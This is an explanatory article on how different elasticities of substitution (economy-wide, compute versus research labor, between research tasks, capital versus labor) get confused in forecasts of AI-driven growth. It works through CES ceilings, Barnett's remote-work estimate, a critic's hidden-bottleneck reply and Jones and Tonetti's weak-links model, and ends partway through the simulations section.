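# How different elasticities of substitution are confused in arguments about AI acceleration

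## What an elasticity of substitution is, and which pairs of inputs are at issue

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. John Hicks introduced it in 1932, Joan Robinson arrived at it independently a year later, and economists have mostly used it to study machines and workers. Arguments about artificial intelligence now depend heavily on it. If AI can do much of the work in an economy but some still needs people, the elasticity between the two sorts of work largely determines whether output multiplies or rises slowly. If AI can do AI research, a different elasticity affects whether progress can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

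Arguments about AI acceleration involve at least three pairs of inputs. There is little direct evidence on any of them, and writers often use an estimate for some other pair instead, such as capital and labor in factories. The switch is easy to miss because the symbol and the formula are the same for every pair.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If butter becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to margarine, and a baker responds by using 3 percent more margarine per kilogram of butter, σ is 3. For eggs and flour in a sponge cake, σ is close to 0, because the recipe fails without either and the baker hardly changes their ratio when eggs become more expensive.

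Economists call inputs with σ above 1 gross substitutes and inputs with σ below 1 gross complements. The dividing line is 1 because, when an ingredient's price rises, its share of the baker's budget falls if σ is above 1 and grows if σ is below 1. It grows in the second case because the quantity bought falls by less than the price rises. With AI, the interesting case is usually the reverse, where one input becomes nearly free and its quantity rises sharply while the quantity of the other stays the same. For example, a bakery might have unlimited eggs but only one sack of flour, which limits it to one sack's worth of cake.

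### The formula and its two parameters

To calculate with σ, economists usually put the inputs into a CES function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution), a formula that combines inputs into output with the same elasticity at every input ratio. For inputs X and Z and output Y:

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much each input matters. The exponent ρ, the substitution parameter, is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = X^a·Z^(1−a), which has long been standard in growth economics.

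Some authors report σ and others ρ, and the two are easy to confuse because similar values can have opposite meanings. A σ of 0.5 describes fairly strong complements, while a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to σ = 2 and so describes substitutes. Similarly, σ = 0 means that the inputs cannot replace each other at all, while ρ = 0 is the Cobb–Douglas case. Specialists make mistakes with ρ too. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, bases its analysis on tasks with an elasticity below one, but the printed chapter attaches the condition ρ > 0 to the first formula that uses it. A marginal note on Charles Jones's own copy corrects this to ρ < 0. Notation also varies between papers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses ε for the elasticity and defines ρ as (ε − 1)/ε.

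### The ceiling

Complements matter so much in this debate because they put a ceiling on output. Let X grow without limit while Z stays fixed. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks toward zero and the first term in the bracket disappears. What remains is

Y_max^ρ = (1 − a)·Z^ρ

Now divide both sides by the starting level of output, raised to the same power. In a competitive market the right-hand side, (1 − a)·Z^ρ/Y^ρ, is the fixed input's share of total cost at the start. Call that share c. Then (Y_max/Y)^ρ = c, and taking the root gives the largest possible multiple of today's output:

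Y_max/Y = (1/c)^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the same expression for an economy in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. For example, when σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If both inputs start at 1 with equal shares, output is 1/(0.5/X + 0.5/Z), which rises from 1 to 2 as X goes to infinity and Z stays at 1.

The table gives the ceiling for other elasticities when the fixed input initially accounts for half of total cost. Two more columns show how much output rises when the other input doubles and when it grows a hundredfold.

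| σ | ρ | Output after a doubling | Output after a 100-fold increase | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.61 | −0.64 | 1.36 | 2.73 | 3 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 1.38 | 3.72 | 5 |
| 5/6 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 5.99 | 32 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.40 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 10 | none |

The ceiling rises steeply as σ nears 1, increasing a hundredfold between 0.7 and 0.9. Over the same range, the effect of doubling an input changes by about 2 percent, far too little for most economic data to detect. So an estimate of σ can fit modest historical changes well and still leave the ceiling almost undetermined. The formula also assumes that the elasticity measured near today's input ratio holds at ratios thousands of times larger, which modest changes can't test.

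Even rounding ρ can change the ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on AI progress, converts a σ of 0.7 into a ρ of −0.4 instead of −0.43, and so gets a ceiling of about 6 where the table has 5. That difference is harmless, but at σ = 0.9, rounding ρ from −0.11 to −0.1 would double the ceiling from 512 to 1,024.

The cost share matters about as much as the elasticity, though it is discussed less. At σ = 0.7, a fixed input with 70 percent of initial cost caps output at 2.3 times its starting level, however much the other input grows, and one with 30 percent caps it at nearly 17 times. An even split is convenient to assume, but there is no special reason to think it is right. The cap is very low when the abundant input is a small part of the economy. Software accounts for around 2 percent of US GDP, and Jones and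 Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise GDP by only about 2 percent at σ = 0.5.

The formula also assumes that the amount of Z never changes, which may be wrong for labor. If AI takes over half the work in an economy, the people who used to do it can move to the other half. A CES function has constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), so doubling Z doubles the ceiling, from 2 to 4 at σ = 0.5.

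### Which inputs?

The *economy elasticity* is the elasticity of substitution between work AI can do and work only humans can do in producing goods and services. For example, building a house takes drawings, permit applications, orders for materials, and a plumber to run the pipes. Software may eventually do all the paperwork at almost no cost. The economy elasticity describes how far cheap, abundant paperwork can make up for a shortage of plumbers.

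The *compute elasticity* is the elasticity of substitution in AI research between research labor, human or AI, and the computing power used for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) presents arguments for both a high and a low value. If an AI company doubled its research staff without buying new chips, the researchers could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, which would make labor a good substitute for compute. But someone eventually has to test the ideas, and the tests need chips no matter how clever the staff are.

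The *research-task elasticity* is the elasticity of substitution between automated and unautomated tasks within research. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than computers had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Economists call a task like choosing the hypothesis a weak link, meaning that its low output limits total output because tasks are complements.

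The *capital–labor elasticity* is the one economists have measured most. It measures how much a plant, an industry or a whole country shifts between capital and labor when their relative price changes. An example is how many more machines per worker a furniture factory installs when wages rise relative to the cost of machinery. Most estimates are below 1. This elasticity does not specifically concern AI, research or computing power.

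The two research elasticities apply at different levels. Automated and human-only tasks combine into research labor, which combines with experiments to produce progress. A ceiling at either level is enough to hold back progress, so a forecaster can learn little about one elasticity from a reassuring estimate of the other. For example, a laboratory whose tasks are highly substitutable could still run out of chips, and every project could be waiting for one person's approval in a laboratory where chips are only a minor constraint.

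### Substitutes within a task, complements between tasks

AI can be a perfect substitute for people at one task without being a close substitute for them in research as a whole, and people often confuse the two. Suppose an AI system writes test code exactly as well as a junior engineer. Each copy then replaces one engineer, however many copies are running, so σ for that task is infinite. But writing test code is only one of many research tasks, and the others may be complements to it.

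Task models of production separate substitution within a task from substitution across tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's version, a task's output is the capital assigned to it times capital's productivity there, plus the labor assigned to it times labor's productivity there, so capital and labor are perfect substitutes within the task. A CES function with σ below 1 then combines the tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research the same way. Human and AI work add up on automated tasks, only human work counts on the rest, and σ across tasks is 0.61 in the main calibration.

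Tadepalli uses this structure because the usual model lumps all research labor into one quantity. That model has the odd implication that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This doesn't follow if tasks are complementary, because adding students doesn't help with a task that no student can do.

The two levels also explain why a capital–labor estimate is a poor proxy for an elasticity between tasks, even in an ordinary factory. When wages rise, a firm can shift resources among tasks without changing who or what does each one, and it can also hand some tasks over from people to machines. The measured capital–labor elasticity reflects both responses, while the task elasticity reflects only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat capital–labor estimates as an upper bound on the elasticity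 between tasks, and use 0.3 in their own calculations, which is at the low end of published figures.

### Compute and capital each have several meanings

"Compute" is shorthand for computing power, and an AI company uses it for at least three purposes. *Training compute* is for producing models to release. *Inference compute* is for running trained models, including any AI systems that do research. *Experiment compute*, which Whitfill and Wu call research compute, is for testing research ideas, typically by training many smaller or partial models. The same chips can often serve all three purposes, and the company decides how to divide them.

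The compute elasticity is between experiment compute and research labor. Inference compute counts toward labor because it determines how many AI researchers can work at once. If a company with fixed hardware moves chips from experiments to inference, it has more AI researchers but can run fewer experiments. When algorithms improve, the same inference chips support more AI researchers, which is how software progress could reinforce itself.

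Papers that use the word "compute" may therefore reach different conclusions without contradicting each other. Tadepalli uses the word to mean inference compute, and states that the model does not describe the conditions under which a shortage of training or experiment compute would stop acceleration. Whitfill and Wu's elasticity concerns the experiments that Tadepalli leaves out, so Tadepalli's σ does not measure the experiment bottleneck.

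"Capital" is similarly ambiguous. Trammell and Korinek distinguish equipment, which workers use, from robots, which do the workers' jobs. In one of their models, a single stock of capital is split between the two uses. Equipment is a complement to labor in the everyday sense that workers need tools, while robots add to the labor force. Historical estimates of the capital–labor elasticity come from periods when nearly all capital was equipment, so they are weak evidence about robots and even weaker evidence about AI systems that replace researchers.

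AI chips can serve as either capital or labor. They are equipment when they run a researcher's experiments, but closer to workers when they run AI researchers. When Forethought's note applies the two-input formula to AI research, it relabels labor as "cognitive labor" and capital as "compute". Treating experiment compute as capital makes some sense, since it is a kind of equipment. But an elasticity estimated for machine tools is still not an estimate for experiments, as the note itself argues at length.

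### Diminishing returns are a separate question

A shortage of experiments or of human judgment is one way for an AI research boom to run out. Good ideas may also become harder to find, and that has nothing to do with σ. Growth economists keep the two apart with an idea production function, which Whitfill and Wu write as

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ

Here A is the quality of algorithms (in models of the whole economy, the level of technology), dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, F is research effort, and θ sets the scale. The speed of progress depends on how advanced the technology already is and on how much effort goes into improving it. The elasticity of substitution is a parameter of F, which is a CES combination of inputs such as research labor and experiment compute. The exponents φ and λ describe what happens after those inputs have been combined.

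The exponent φ captures whether ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ·A^(φ−1)·F^λ. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises unless research effort keeps increasing. AI research has concrete examples of gains that nobody can repeat: Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. (Tadepalli writes the exponent as 1 − β, so that a larger β means faster-growing difficulty.)

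The exponent λ, which is at most 1, captures duplication among researchers who work in parallel. Duplication is easy to confuse with complementarity, since both make an extra researcher worth less than the last. But duplication puts no ceiling on the speed of progress. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times the effort makes progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times the effort makes it a hundred times as fast. Complementarity does impose a ceiling, because it limits F itself. If F can rise no more than fivefold and λ is 0.5, progress can speed up by a factor of at most about 2.2. Forethought's note treats the output of the CES function as the pace of software progress, which amounts to setting λ to 1.

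Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising, so that the model reaches infinity in finite time. Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers, the stock of chips is fixed, and research labor and experiments are gross substitutes. Better algorithms then allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, so effort F grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for F makes dA/dt proportional to A^(φ+λ). If φ + λ equals 1, growth is steady and exponential. If it is below 1, growth slows. If it exceeds 1 by an amount x, A reaches infinity in 1/(x·g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. With x = 0.2 and a starting growth rate of 50 percent a year, compounded continuously, that takes ten years. In reality, physical limits would intervene before then.

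Economists don't always use "explosive" so strictly. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but output is finite on any given date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. In their examples, automating all production of goods while technology improves at a steady rate gives Type I, and automating all production of ideas gives Type II. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software while hardware stays fixed. Tadepalli defines it by a sustained rise in the growth rate, but in that model the same conditions also send technology to infinity in finite time.

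Whitfill and Wu show how the condition for explosive growth changes with the compute elasticity, σ. When σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, as in the example. When σ = 1, it becomes φ + (1 − γ)·λ > 1, where γ is the weight on experiment compute. Fixed compute doesn't cap research effort in this case, but it still weakens the feedback. When σ is below 1, fixed compute does cap effort, and explosive growth requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce explosive growth without AI.

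Some made-up values show that answering one question does not answer the other. If φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, the sum is 1.2, so growth explodes if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and experiment compute has half the weight, the relevant sum is 0.8 and growth slows, even though the table above lists no ceiling for that case. If σ is below 1, growth also slows eventually. If φ is 0.1 instead, the sum is at most 0.9 and growth does not explode however easily researchers can do without experiments, so correcting σ may not change a forecast's conclusion.

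Estimating σ also requires different evidence from estimating the strength of diminishing returns. For σ, we need to observe how the mix of inputs responds to prices. The strength of diminishing returns can instead be inferred from growth rates, as the research institute Epoch AI explains in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Under the conventional model, if algorithm quality has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it, this indicates that returns are strong enough for an explosion once AI does the research. When A and F both grow at constant rates, the growth rate of A divided by that of F equals λ/(1 − φ), and with φ below 1 this ratio is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is. The calculation does not show how progress would go if labor multiplied and experiments did not.

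*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors and finds that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In this model, higher output funds more research, so inputs that are fixed in a software-only model can grow.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers whether diminishing returns, hard-to-automate tasks or compute constraints would prevent an explosion. It concludes that diminishing returns probably would not, though the data are limited and the models stylized. Hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent one either, if automation advances quickly enough. The evidence on compute is mixed, and much depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, which nobody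 has yet established.

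## Barnett's estimate from remote work (2025)

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, Matthew Barnett asked how much the US economy would grow if AI could do all remote work, meaning work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. Epoch AI says the newsletter's posts reflect their authors' views. Barnett asked this because AI has advanced faster at knowledge work than at robotics, so it may take over most desk jobs while people still clean houses and install pipes. The answer depends on the economy elasticity, which Barnett thinks is probably high.

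### The share of remote work and the elasticity

To estimate how much work is remote, Barnett had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The model labeled about 34 percent of tasks as remote, and Barnett checked a small random sample by hand. Only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote. Dingel and Neiman had earlier found that people could do 37 percent of US jobs, which pay 46 percent of wages, entirely from home. Barnett suspects that the pandemic, which prompted their study, had lowered the standard for doing a job adequately when working remotely.

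Remote work is a rough proxy for the work AI can do. Research by Schubert (2025) gives this proxy some support. According to UCLA Anderson Review, companies that depend heavily on remote workers are the most eager to invest in AI, and more of their AI tools go into remote jobs. But the same article describes high-level decisions and frequent dealings with customers or colleagues as hard to automate, and people often do both from home.

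Barnett used the pandemic as evidence about the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett reasoned that GDP would have fallen much more if the two kinds of work were strong complements. A CES function fitted to US data since 2008 gave σ = 12.9, an estimate Barnett would take with a "huge grain of salt".

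Barnett also looked at a different pair, skilled and unskilled labor. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates of the elasticity between them found that most lie between 1 and 3, and that the true value may be closer to 4 because journals tend to publish lower estimates. Skilled work corresponds only loosely to remote work. *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2024) reports that Americans with at least a bachelor's degree worked a full day at home on 8.6 percent of days in 2017–2019, compared with 1.9 percent for people with a high school degree or less. But some highly skilled workers, such as surgeons, have to be there in person. Barnett chose 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound, a value that economists have used for food and other goods.

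### The two headline results

Barnett puts remote work R and in-person work N into a CES function, with a weight of 0.34 on R. Let both start at 1, multiply R by 1,000 and keep N fixed. When σ = 10, ρ is 0.9 and output is

Y = (0.34 × 1,000^0.9 + 0.66)^(1/0.9) ≈ 303

When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is

Y = 1/(0.34/1,000 + 0.66) ≈ 1.51

The two calculations differ only in the elasticity, so the elasticity alone turns a 50 percent gain into a 300-fold one. The weight matters much less. A weight of 0.46, Dingel and Neiman's estimate of remote work's share of wages, would make the gains 85 percent and 423-fold. That weight may be better than Barnett's 34 percent, which counts all tasks equally, because the weight should reflect what each kind of work costs.

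The table gives results for the other elasticities Barnett considered, and for σ = 1.

| σ | Where the value comes from | Remote work × 100 | Remote work × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Food and other goods | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 1 | Dividing line, for comparison | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| 4 | Skilled and unskilled labor | 26 | 241 |
| 10 | Barnett's optimistic scenario | 31 | 303 |
| 12.9 | Fit to US data, mostly from the pandemic | 32 | 312 |

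Above 4, the exact elasticity hardly matters, since even perfect substitutes would only bring the last column to 341. The weakness of the 12.9 estimate is therefore not a problem if the true elasticity is well above 1, but it is if the true elasticity is below 1.

Barnett's written conclusions are more cautious than the formula's results. He considers a tenfold expansion probable and a hundredfold one possible. A 300-fold rise within a decade would require growth of about 77 percent a year. In his pessimistic scenario, output still doubles, because half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person jobs. If 34 of every 100 workers are remote at the start, the number of in-person workers rises from 66 to 83, which raises the figure of 1.51 to 1.90. With σ = 10, the same move makes almost no difference.

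### A bottleneck that the aggregate hides

In a published reply to Barnett, a critic objects to using one constant elasticity for such a large change. An aggregate elasticity describes how easily remote work replaces in-person work at today's mix of the two. It is an average over many kinds of production, and the weights shift as remote work becomes cheaper. An essential task that only people on site can do may account for too little spending to affect the average now, but as everything else becomes abundant, its share of spending grows and pulls the average down.

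In the critic's model, a high starting elasticity is compatible with very different increases in output. The model has an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, which use both kinds of work in different proportions. In one version, the aggregate elasticity starts slightly above 10, but output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level. In another, it starts at 9.6, and output rises about 50-fold because most of the work moves into accounting.

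The same thing happens in a simpler economy of 100 workers who all earn the same wage. Thirty-four do remote work. Another 56 work in person, but remote workers could replace them perfectly, as a video link might replace a receptionist. The last ten are electricians, and σ is 0.5 between their work and everyone else's. If remote work grows by a factor of R and nobody changes jobs, then

G = (34R + 56)/90

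Y = 1/(0.9/G + 0.1)

where G is the combined work of the 90 people who aren't electricians. At the start, the aggregate elasticity between remote and in-person work is about 8.7. The table compares this economy with one in which the elasticity stays at 8.7 forever.

| Remote work | Output if σ stays at 8.7 | Output with electricians | Aggregate σ with electricians |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.7 |
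| × 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 3.6 |
| × 10 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.75 |
| × 100 | 31 | 8.1 | 0.51 |
| × 1,000 | 297 | 9.8 | 0.50 |

After remote work doubles, output in the two economies differs by about a quarter of a percent, too little to detect in national accounts. When remote work has grown tenfold, the aggregate elasticity in the economy with electricians is below 1. Output there can never exceed ten times its starting level, even though electricians initially earned only a tenth of all wages.

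That limit assumes nobody retrains. If the other 90 people all became electricians while AI did their old jobs, electrical work would grow tenfold, and a 1,000-fold increase in remote work would raise output about 81-fold. The critic agrees that reallocating workers is vital when bottlenecks appear early and calls for research on how easily displaced workers can change tasks.

The critic shows that a hidden bottleneck is possible, but whether the real economy has one depends on elasticities in particular industries, which are hard to measure. The critic cites estimates near zero for how US industries substitute among the inputs they buy from one another, and concludes that Barnett's 0.5 is too high for a lower bound. But those estimates measure substitution between yet another pair of things. A car factory's inability to replace steel with rubber is little evidence of whether a household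 can replace an electrician with software, so using the critic's low estimates requires as much justification as using Barnett's food figure.

Barnett responded to the critic by email, shared the code and corrected an error in the graphs. He also said he would soon update the article to vary how many displaced workers can change tasks, and it now includes the assumption that half of them do. It still uses a constant elasticity and does not address the argument about hidden bottlenecks.

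### Working from home and replacement by AI

The critic also doubts that the pandemic revealed even the starting elasticity. The tasks that moved online were probably the easiest to move, and government stimulus supported output at the same time. Both would make remote and in-person work look more substitutable than they are.

British data illustrate the first problem. Eberly, Haskel and Mizen (2021), in *“Potential Capital,” Working From Home, and Economic Resilience*, estimate the elasticity between labor at home and labor at the workplace across 13 industries. They treat the cost of distancing, masks and other precautions as an increase in the price of workplace labor, and look at how far firms shifted work home in response. This is much closer to the definition of σ than Barnett's inference from GDP. Their estimates run from 1.14 to just above 3. The lowest is too imprecise to rule out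 values well below 1, and it rises to 1.95 when they leave out hotels and restaurants, the industry where remote work was least useful. Hotel staff can't clean rooms from home, so employers furloughed many of them.

In the United States, Davis and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 3.6 between full days at home and full days at the office, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.002 to 6.105. They call these complements, meaning that neither replaces the other perfectly, but under the standard definition an elasticity of 3.6 makes them gross substitutes. The estimate covers only people whose occupations allow both. Their *Winners and Losers from the Work-from-Home Technology Boon* (2024) puts those occupations at less than half of US workers.

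Using 3.6 instead of 10 in Barnett's formula would still give a nearly 230-fold rise, so a better estimate of the elasticity between home and office work would not overturn his conclusion. The larger problem is that the formula needs the elasticity between different tasks, such as accounting and plumbing. The home–office elasticity describes substitution within one task, as when an accountant does the same work at home instead of at the office. To predict the effect of AI, we need to know how far a thousand times as much accounting could make up for a shortage of plumbing. The pandemic did not test this, because accountants working from home did not replace plumbers.

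The change was also far smaller than the one Barnett considers. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, work from home rose from 5 percent of US workdays in 2019 to more than 60 percent during the pandemic, about a 12-fold increase, and was still 25 percent in May 2026. Most of that increase came from people leaving the office, whereas AI would add remote work without taking anyone away from in-person jobs.

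The pandemic may be better evidence of how much work can be done remotely than of σ. Barnett acknowledges that output may have held up because people could always have done a large share of tasks from home, and went to the office only for a small gain in productivity. He argues that this would not change the conclusion, since AI could then take over more of the economy. But the gain in output would still depend on σ. If 60 percent of work were remote and σ were 0.5, output could rise at most 2.5-fold without reallocation. At the same σ, a tenfold rise would require 90 percent of work to be remote. With Barnett's 34 percent and the elasticity of 0.3 between tasks that Jones and Tonetti use, AI could add at most about 20 percent to output.

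### What the estimate implies for AI research

We can infer almost nothing about the pace of AI research from Barnett's estimate. Many research tasks are remote work, so AI might well be able to do them, but the formula models how remote and in-person work combine to produce goods and services. It has no term for experiment compute, and it can't show whether researchers with unlimited AI assistance would run short of experiments or of human judgment. It also holds technology fixed. Barnett mentions that AI could speed up its own development and other research, but leaves modeling those effects to future work.

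The 1,000-fold increase also requires much more hardware. Barnett calculates that ten billion digital workers running continuously would need the equivalent of about 250 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. A software intelligence explosion, by definition, happens without additional hardware, so the estimate is more relevant to scenarios in which a growing economy pays for more chips and research. Even there, it shows only how much output could increase.

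Barnett did not apply his high elasticity to AI research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he and Ege Erdil write that they know of no good estimate of the elasticity between research effort and experiments, and they use a figure of 0.7 from US manufacturing as a guide.

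## Jones and Tonetti on weak links in production and research (2026)

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, expect much less from AI than Barnett does, at least for the next few decades. In Barnett's optimistic scenario, output rises 300-fold when AI does a third of the economy's tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if infinitely productive machines took over tasks that account for a third of GDP, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. Most of the difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, which is 10 in Barnett's scenario and 0.3 in theirs. They also model research, which Barnett left out, and use the same elasticity of 0.3 for it.

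### How automation works in the model

Output in the model requires a fixed set of tasks, and firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a forklift driver costs a warehouse $30 an hour and moves 60 pallets in that time, or 50 cents a pallet. A robot that rents for $12 an hour and moves 20 pallets costs 60 cents a pallet, so the driver keeps the job. When a better robot moves 24 pallets an hour for the same rent, the costs are equal and the warehouse switches.

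Switching from the driver to the robot saves nothing at that moment. The gain comes later, as the robot keeps improving while the driver barely improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in every part of the US economy they studied, machines' productivity at their tasks rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's.

Improving the same machines at the same tasks has less and less effect, however, because tasks are complements. As moving pallets gets cheaper, it makes up a smaller share of the warehouse's costs, and the next improvement matters less. Lasting growth therefore requires handing new tasks to machines. According to their accounting, if US businesses had stopped doing so in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. (Productivity growth here means output growth that additional workers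 and capital don't explain.)

These figures depend on an estimate of how fast businesses automated tasks, which no official statistic records. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and estimate how many were automated in each decade. By this estimate, the automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and little of the historical finding remains.

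The model builds on one that Joseph Zeira published in 1998, which Aghion, Jones and Jones later applied to AI. They drew on William Baumol's "cost disease". A string quartet still needs four players, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods, which keep getting cheaper to make. Growth may then depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues held constant the productivity of people and machines at each task, and assumed a pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti let this productivity grow, estimate its growth from US data, and make the pace of automation depend on research.

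### Where 0.3 comes from

No one has directly measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between all the tasks in an economy, so Jones and Tonetti begin with capital–labor estimates. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues with a mean of 0.3, a 2025 paper by Alwyn Young with estimates of about 0.4 to 0.5, and somewhat higher figures from Oberfield and Raval. They treat these as upper bounds on σ, because capital–labor estimates also reflect firms shifting tasks from workers to machines.

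The argument is sound within the model, but it sets only an upper bound, and the true σ could be far below the capital–labor elasticity. The value of 0.3 is a choice consistent with that bound rather than a measurement. In the baseline simulation, capital's share of income stays near 37 percent as machines take over more tasks, and a share that stays constant when relative prices change implies an elasticity of 1. An economist measuring the capital–labor elasticity in this simulated economy would therefore find roughly 0.3 from quick responses, before firms could automate anything, and roughly 1 from very slow ones. How much to subtract from a published estimate thus depends on how long the firms in the data had to adjust.

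The other evidence is computers' share of US business income, which rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful. If σ were above 1, that share would have grown as computers became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti conclude that σ is below 1.

The fall in computers' share is good evidence against an elasticity above 1, but weak evidence on whether σ is 0.3 or 0.8. Suppose computers had kept doing the same tasks since 2000 while their effective price, relative to other inputs, fell tenfold. With σ at 0.3, their share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to about 0.9 percent. A drop to the actual figure of 3.0 percent would require σ to be about 0.84. The model can still fit that figure with σ at 0.3, because computers also took over new tasks, which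 raised their share. But inferring σ then requires knowing how many tasks they took over, which again depends on ChatGPT's lists.

The March 2026 draft uses σ = 0.3 and includes a warning that its numbers may change. The blog Bayesian Investor, which discusses a later version of the paper, gives σ as 0.2, so the value may already have changed.

### What infinite productivity would add

The ceiling formula from the first section gives the gain if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. The fixed input's cost share is then the remaining tasks' share of GDP. The table shows GDP as a multiple of its starting level.

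| Share of GDP automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The one-third row uses Jones and Tonetti's estimate for all cognitive work. Labor earns about two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of labor's share pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer. Their draft gives a gain of 18 percent for σ = 0.3, though the formula gives 19 percent.

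A figure of 19 percent also appears in Jones's article *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes it as the gain from replacing all cognitive labor, which the post puts at 50 percent of economic inputs. Automating half of GDP gives a 19 percent gain if σ is 0.2, but so does automating a third of GDP, or half of labor income, if σ is 0.3. The 19 percent figure alone therefore doesn't show which elasticity Jones used.

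All of these gains would be larger if displaced workers changed jobs. Suppose the cognitive workers in the one-third row, who are half the labor force, all move into the remaining human tasks and are as productive there as the people already doing them. Labor in those tasks doubles, while capital, which earns the last third of GDP, stays the same. With σ = 0.3 and so ρ = −2.33,

Y = [(1/3)·2^ρ + 1/3]^(1/ρ) ≈ 1.48

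The gain is 48 percent instead of the headline 19 percent, with no change in σ. That is still tiny compared with Barnett's 300-fold increase.

Jones also argues that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner even as they delay its benefits. Breaking one link can do great damage, for example if someone uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. In the CES formula with σ = 0.3, an infinite supply of software adds 0.9 percent to GDP, but losing 90 percent of existing software would cut GDP by about half, if the elasticity stayed constant over such a large change and nobody found a workaround.

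### Research made from the same goods as everything else

So far, σ has described the production of goods and services. Jones and Tonetti extend it to research by assuming that the economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on producing ideas. That spending is the research effort in the idea production function from the first section. Economists call this a "lab equipment" model because research uses goods of every kind, not just researchers' time.

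As a result, a dollar of research requires the same mix of tasks as a dollar of anything else. If robots learn to install roofs, research becomes cheaper by the same proportion as housing, and if nobody can automate kindergarten teaching, research is held back as much as the rest of the economy. The research-task elasticity is 0.3 because the economy elasticity is 0.3, and no data about research went into that estimate.

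This simplification is reasonable for a study of the whole economy over a century. Research budgets pay for buildings, instruments, electricity and administrators as well as scientists, and Jones and Tonetti wanted a single process of automation to cover both goods and ideas. But citing their 0.3 as a finding about research would be a mistake.

### The simulations

New ideas raise the productivity of machines much more than that of people, so firms automate more tasks. Output then grows and funds more research, which produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop from 2020 onward in two versions, both with σ at 0.3. Machine productivity grows faster than human productivity by 3.6 percentage points a year in one version, as in US private business since 1950, and by 9.5 points in the other, as in the computer industry.

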